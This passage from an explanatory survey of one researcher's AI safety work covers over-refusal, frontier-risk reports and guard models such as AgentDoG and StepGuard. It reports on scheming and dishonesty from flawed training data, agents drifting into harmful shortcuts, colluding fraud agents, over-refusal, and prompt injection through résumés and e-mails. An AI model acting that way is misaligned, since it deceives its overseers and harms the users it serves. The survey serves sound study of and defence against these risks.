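| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% |

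The abstract reports that X-Boundary reduces over-refusal by "about 20%", which is the 20-percentage-point gap between X-Boundary and circuit breaking on Llama-3-8B. X-Boundary increases over-refusal compared with the original model, but it protects nearly as well as circuit breaking and refuses far fewer harmless requests than circuit breaking does.

The attack in the table comes from the same work as the multi-turn training conversations, so it is not a fully independent test. The other two attacks are better evidence. On Llama-3-8B, their success rates fell from 25 to 1 percent and from 34 to 10 percent. Similarly, one of the four over-refusal tests shares its source with the borderline training questions. On the other three, with Qwen2.5-7B, adding borderline questions to the training data cut over-refusal by about 6 points, and adding the separation term cut it by almost 10 more.

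Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were harder to protect. Even with X-Boundary, the main attack succeeded 34 percent of the time on one small DeepSeek-R1 model from January 2025 and 43.5 percent of the time on another.

Lu and colleagues also report that training converged 18 to 26 percent sooner with X-Boundary. Their evidence is mainly the measured training curves. Their supporting theorem shows that tightly clustered representations vary little from sample to sample, which does not prove that training is faster.

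### When the text gives the image away

Like a probe, a safety score can mislead when a model reaches the right answer without using the information being tested. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in safety tests for models that accept images. In four older tests, adding the image to the text changed a safety classifier's judgment from safe to harmful in fewer than 1 percent of the examples, so a model could pass by reading the question and ignoring the image.

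VLSBench pairs 2,241 images with questions that sound harmless on their own. For example, a picture of drugs and syringes comes with a question about getting "fast results with this equipment". In tests of 2024 versions, GPT-4o responded safely to 21 percent of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50 percent. Safety training on text alone had brought one open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, above 95 percent on several older tests, but it scored only 14 percent on VLSBench. GPT-4o helped to write and filter the examples and also graded the answers, so its weaknesses may affect the scores. Liu was joint first author, listed second of five, and ACL published the paper in 2025.

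### The interaction formula returns

Liu's doctoral research used an interaction formula to describe what a network has learned. REEF, SPIN and X-Boundary do not use that formula. SPIN and X-Boundary change a network, while REEF compares one network with another.

*Cooperative or Competitive?* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an ACL paper on which Liu was third of seven authors, applies the same formula to attention heads instead of words or image patches. The team masked a head by making it attend almost equally to every token, and they scored the model's output the same way Liu's 2023 paper had. They sorted the heads in each layer into eight groups, which gives a manageable 256 combinations.

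Few combinations of heads had a large positive interaction. Most interactions were near zero, and some were negative, meaning the heads did worse together than their separate effects would suggest. Qu and colleagues then left the group with the strongest positive interaction unchanged and spread out the other heads' attention wherever it was concentrated on a few tokens. Average accuracy on eight text-classification tests rose from 66.5 to 77.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.8 to 80.3 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, both 2024 models. More than a third of the Llama gain came from a single test, where accuracy rose from 11.6 to 43.8 percent. On multiple-choice questions, the average gains were only 1.7 to 2.9 points.

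Other researchers took up similar ideas. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) treats attention heads as players that compete during training and often duplicate one another's work. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) used the same interaction measure as Qu and colleagues to decide which heads to remove from a model. Removing 20 percent of the heads in the 2019 model GPT-2 reduced computation by 18 percent but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4.

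## Frontier-risk reports and safety checks for AI agents

Besides working on models' internals, Liu has helped build tests of how models behave. Some concern frontier risks, the severe risks that the laboratory's 2025 report covers. Others test agents, which can delete files or send money as well as write something harmful.

### Two reports on frontier risk

In July 2025, Chen and colleagues assessed 18 models in seven risk areas. They used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as thresholds for intolerable risk, and none of the models crossed a red line. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line (the green zone) normally with continued monitoring. A model between the lines (the yellow zone) needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is lower.

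Liu was one of five "leads" on that report, each of whom managed a sub-team, though the authorship notes do not specify which one Liu managed. Bowen Zhou was scientific director, and Chaochao Lu and Jing Shao were the overall technical leads. Concordia AI, a partner organisation, carried out the biological and chemical tests. Liu had a more senior role in version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, as co-lead with Yi Yu and Jie Zhang among 21 authors (Liu, Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That version covers 13 models, none of them among the original 18, and proposes ways to reduce some of the risks.

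| Area | Result in July 2025 | Change in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | Harder tests and a method for repairing software |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Ten more models tested; training to resist persuasion |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Tests of how flawed training data spreads dishonesty |
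| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green | Tests of agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A new test scenario |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No update |

The summary table in version 1.5 no longer has a column for zones, and the abstract and introduction don't place any model in one, so it is hard to tell whether newer models are closer to a red line than older ones. Testing ended on 31 January 2026, so the results don't cover any model released since.

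The 2025 finding that no model crossed a red line is also weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues call their thresholds preliminary and accept that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than their tests did. For uncontrolled AI research, they tested whether models appear to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, but they say they did not assess systems that could automate research. They also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

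Their collusion experiment shows why a single model's score can be misleading. The team simulated a social network with 100 ordinary agents and 10 fraudsters, all run by language models. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, they defrauded 41 percent of the ordinary agents if they could coordinate and 17 percent if they could not. Weaker models defrauded very few, mainly because they rarely managed to turn a private conversation into a payment, so a low fraud rate can reflect a lack of skill rather than good behaviour. The team assigned this risk no zone because it also depends on the people and institutions around the models.

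### Dishonesty, drifting agents and persuasion

Version 1.5 adds an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. Researchers further train a finished chat model on flawed answers, such as insecure code or subtle factual errors. They question it on unrelated subjects, often in high-stakes situations, and look for statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that making 1 to 5 percent of the data flawed was enough to cause dishonesty in other domains.

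One percent of a 10,000-example training set is 100 examples, which a developer could easily miss. Reducing the share of flawed examples improved honesty only marginally. The team still considers this filtering a necessary first step, but on this evidence, it may not help much if even a small share of flawed examples remains.

The other main addition is "misevolution", in which agents develop unsafe behavior as they accumulate memories and tools. An agent that keeps records of past tasks may learn that a shortcut worked well and then use it where it does harm. For example, a customer-service agent might learn that refunds bring high ratings and start giving them to customers who aren't entitled to them. An agent can also write a tool with a security flaw, or pick up a malicious one, and keep using it in later tasks.

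Safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against this. The team also monitored agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It found no clear decline in their safety, so contact with other agents' posts does not necessarily cause drift. Liu also co-wrote separate papers on both subjects, one on dishonesty in Findings of ACL 2026 and *Your Agent May Misevolve* at ICLR 2026.

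The persuasion tests used ten models to try to change another language model's attitudes and votes. The models reversed an attitude in 82 to 99 percent of attempts and changed a vote in 65 to 94 percent. These figures do not measure how easily the same models would persuade people. Only the 2025 report tested persuasion of people.

To reduce the risk, the team trained two older Qwen models to hold their positions, using 9,566 records of human behaviour to which GPT-4o had added reasoning. The team reported that the smaller model's opinion shifted 62.36 percent less after training. That figure relies on a printed starting average of 3.56, but the eight results listed average 3.33, which makes the fall about 60 percent. More importantly, the training protects the model being persuaded but does not make the persuading model less manipulative. It could also make a model resist good arguments,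 because it rewards consistency on topics where the model already has a strong view.

For cyber security, the team set an attacking agent against a defending agent that repaired each flaw the attacker found. None of the defender's repairs broke the service when it had the attacker's detailed reports, compared with up to 60 percent of repairs by agents that only cooperated.

Both reports call AI safety "a global public good" and urge collective action through transparent, collaborative risk management. Their authors take this position jointly, and neither report attributes it to Liu personally.

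### AgentDoG: judging the whole record of a task

Most older guard models judge a user's message or a model's reply, so they can miss a harmful step in the middle of a task that ends with a harmless-looking summary. *AgentDoG* (2026), by Liu, Ren and colleagues, presented a guard model that reads the whole trajectory, meaning the request, the agent's actions and their results. Liu and Shao co-led the project. The model labels a trajectory unsafe if any step is unsafe. If the agent meets a malicious instruction and refuses it, the trajectory counts as safe.

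A separately trained version diagnoses what went wrong by choosing one of eight sources of risk, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 kinds of harm. Earlier classifications often listed "prompt injection" (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads) alongside "unauthorised access", but a single incident can fit both because the first is a cause and the second is something the agent does. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé and a recruiting agent obeys it by booking an interview. The source is the hidden instruction, the failure is acting on it without checking, and the harm might be an unfair hiring decision.

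Real examples of agents causing harm are scarce, so the team generated its training data. For each trajectory, a program picked a source, a failure mode and a harm, then planned a task in which they could occur. Language models wrote the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. The team produced more than 100,000 trajectories that used about 10,000 tools, and about 52 percent of the generated material passed its quality checks.

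AgentDoG was tested on ATBench, a set of 500 trajectories that use tools absent from its training data. Half of the trajectories are safe. Four language models proposed the labels. People then reviewed all 227 trajectories on which the models disagreed about safety and a fifth of the rest. The four-billion-parameter AgentDoG was right 92.8 percent of the time, against 90.0 percent for GPT-5.2, a much more general model from December 2025. On R-Judge, an older test by other researchers, AgentDoG scored 91.8 percent, just ahead of GPT-5.2 but behind Gemini 3 Flash at 95.2 percent.

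The ATBench result should be read with caution because the same method generated both the test and the training data, which may favor AgentDoG. GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage, since it was one of the four models that proposed labels. Diagnosis was harder for every model. AgentDoG identified the source of risk 82.0 percent of the time and the harm 58.4 percent of the time, but the failure mode (how the agent failed) only 32.4 percent of the time. It was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on all three.

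The project also tries to trace an action to the step that prompted it. If $T_{\le i}$ is the trajectory up to step $i$ and $a$ is the action in question, the score for step $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=\log p(a\mid T_{\le i})-\log p(a\mid T_{\le i-1}).$$

A large score means the action became much more likely once the step was included. The method then tests each sentence in the highest-scoring steps by removing it and by showing it alone. In the résumé case, the hidden instruction scored highest.

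These scores depend on the order of the steps. If two steps carry the same information, the earlier one gets most of the credit. The probabilities in the case studies come from AgentDoG, so they show what makes an action predictable to the guard, which may differ from what caused the agent to take it. Three cases are too few to show how often the two match.

### What version 1.5 changed

*AgentDoG 1.5*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, appeared in May 2026. It keeps the three-part classification but adds categories for two kinds of agent. OpenClaw keeps information between sessions and can act through many applications, while OpenAI's Codex changes software and runs commands. The team built a 500-trajectory test for each. It also trained smaller guards on only about 1,000 examples and released them, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters.

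To choose those examples, the team wrote pairs of answers to sample cases, one that spots the danger and one that misses it. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the model's error on the good and bad answers, which show how that error changes as the weights change. Let $g_z$ be the gradient for a candidate training example $z$. The example's score is essentially

$$s(z)=g_z\cdot(g^+-g^-),$$

averaged over the pairs, with more weight on those where the model already leans towards the good answer. A small training step on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-g_z$. If the score is positive, that step lowers the error on good answers relative to bad ones, so the team kept the highest scorers. The figure of 1,000 therefore refers to what remained after selection from a larger generated pool, for which GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning. It shows that the final training is cheap, not that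 the whole process needs little data.

ATBench had meanwhile grown to 1,000 trajectories and become much harder. The original AgentDoG's score fell from 92.8 to 64.0 percent and GPT-5.2's from 90.0 to 69.0, so AgentDoG went from slightly ahead to five points behind. This suggests that part of its early success was specific to the first version of the test. The new four-billion-parameter guard scored 72.4 percent, close to GPT-5.4 at 73.7, and a variant that combined judgement with diagnosis reached 78.4. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that learning to diagnose risks helps a model judge safety. But the combined variant named the right failure mode only 9.5 percent of the time, so the reason for its gain is unclear.

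The team also used the guard to train safer agents. The guard selected training examples for a small Qwen model and then scored the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28 to 77 percent, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 77 to 53 percent on one test, AgentDojo, and from 49 to 23 percent on another, AgentDyn. Safety training is not the only cause, since training on harmless tool use alone also reduced success on both. Accuracy on a standard test of calling tools correctly rose from 76 to 81 percent. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes the combined training as preserving general usefulness, which is true of this test but not of AgentDojo or AgentDyn.

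In its last experiment, the team placed the guard between an OpenClaw agent and its user, where it could block the final reply. Across 260 attempts to extract hidden instructions and similar information, leaks fell from 109 to 70. Checking only once keeps delays short in tasks that may involve hundreds of tool calls. But blocking the reply cannot undo actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. The team acknowledges this limit and restricted the main experiment to harms that a final check could still prevent.

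### StepGuard: checking before the agent acts

StepGuard, from August 2026, can check each proposed action before the agent carries it out and can also judge completed trajectories. Zheng and colleagues compared it with AgentDoG and with Qwen3-4B, the general model both guards were built from. The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

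| Model | Whole trajectories | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.5% (63.3) | 79.3% (69.2) |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 74.1% (77.8) | 52.5% (61.1) |
| StepGuard | 83.0% (83.3) | 84.8% (84.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% (84.4) | 81.3% (83.3) |

Training made AgentDoG better at classifying whole trajectories but worse than its base model at classifying single actions, a task it wasn't originally designed for. Its main error was raising too many false alarms. In a separate breakdown, it classified 98.8 percent of unsafe examples correctly but only 26.5 percent of safe ones. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, classifying 22.2 percent of unsafe examples and 98.9 percent of safe ones correctly.

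Accuracy can make a guard that approves nearly everything look better than it is. On one of the two single-action tests, Qwen3-Guard caught no unsafe actions but still had an accuracy of about 71 percent. AgentDoG trails its base model on single actions by 8 points in F1, compared with 27 points in accuracy.

StepGuard's training data addresses these faults. The team generates a trajectory with one clearly unsafe action, keeps everything before that action, and writes two safe continuations. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the danger and finishes the task another way. For example, an agent that has just read a malicious e-mail might forward private files, refuse, or ignore the e-mail's instruction and summarise the message. The history is identical in all three cases, so the guard has to judge the action itself. A fourth, harmless trajectory uses the same tools, which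 discourages the guard from flagging an action just because of the tool it uses. Adding these harmless examples raised F1 on one single-action test from 69.2 to 75.2.

After training on 3,000 such examples, StepGuard still flagged too many safe actions. The team then used reinforcement learning that adjusts the weight of safe and unsafe examples. If the guard's accuracy on one type falls behind its accuracy on the other by more than a set tolerance, that type counts for more in the next update. This raised accuracy on safe examples from 69.3 to 78.4 percent and lowered it on unsafe ones from 91.1 to 86.4 percent. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, agents completed 5 to 7 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks, while attacks succeeded only 0.3 points more often.

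The people who built the guards also built many of the tests behind these scores. Liu is an author of both guards and of ATBench, and Yu Li is joint first author of StepGuard and first author of ATBench. Shao co-wrote the paper behind the two single-action tests. StepGuard's training data also follows ATBench's risk types. On whole trajectories, StepGuard ties with GPT-5.4 only because it leads by 5.3 points on ATBench. It trails by almost 3 points on each of the other two whole-trajectory tests.

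Trials with working agents provide more independent evidence, because other researchers designed the tasks. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3 percent, from about 23 to 5 percent, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with openly harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell much further than on the other two benchmarks, from 70.9 to 52.8 percent. Zheng and colleagues found no guard that clearly balanced safety and usefulness well on AgentHarm, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the guard.
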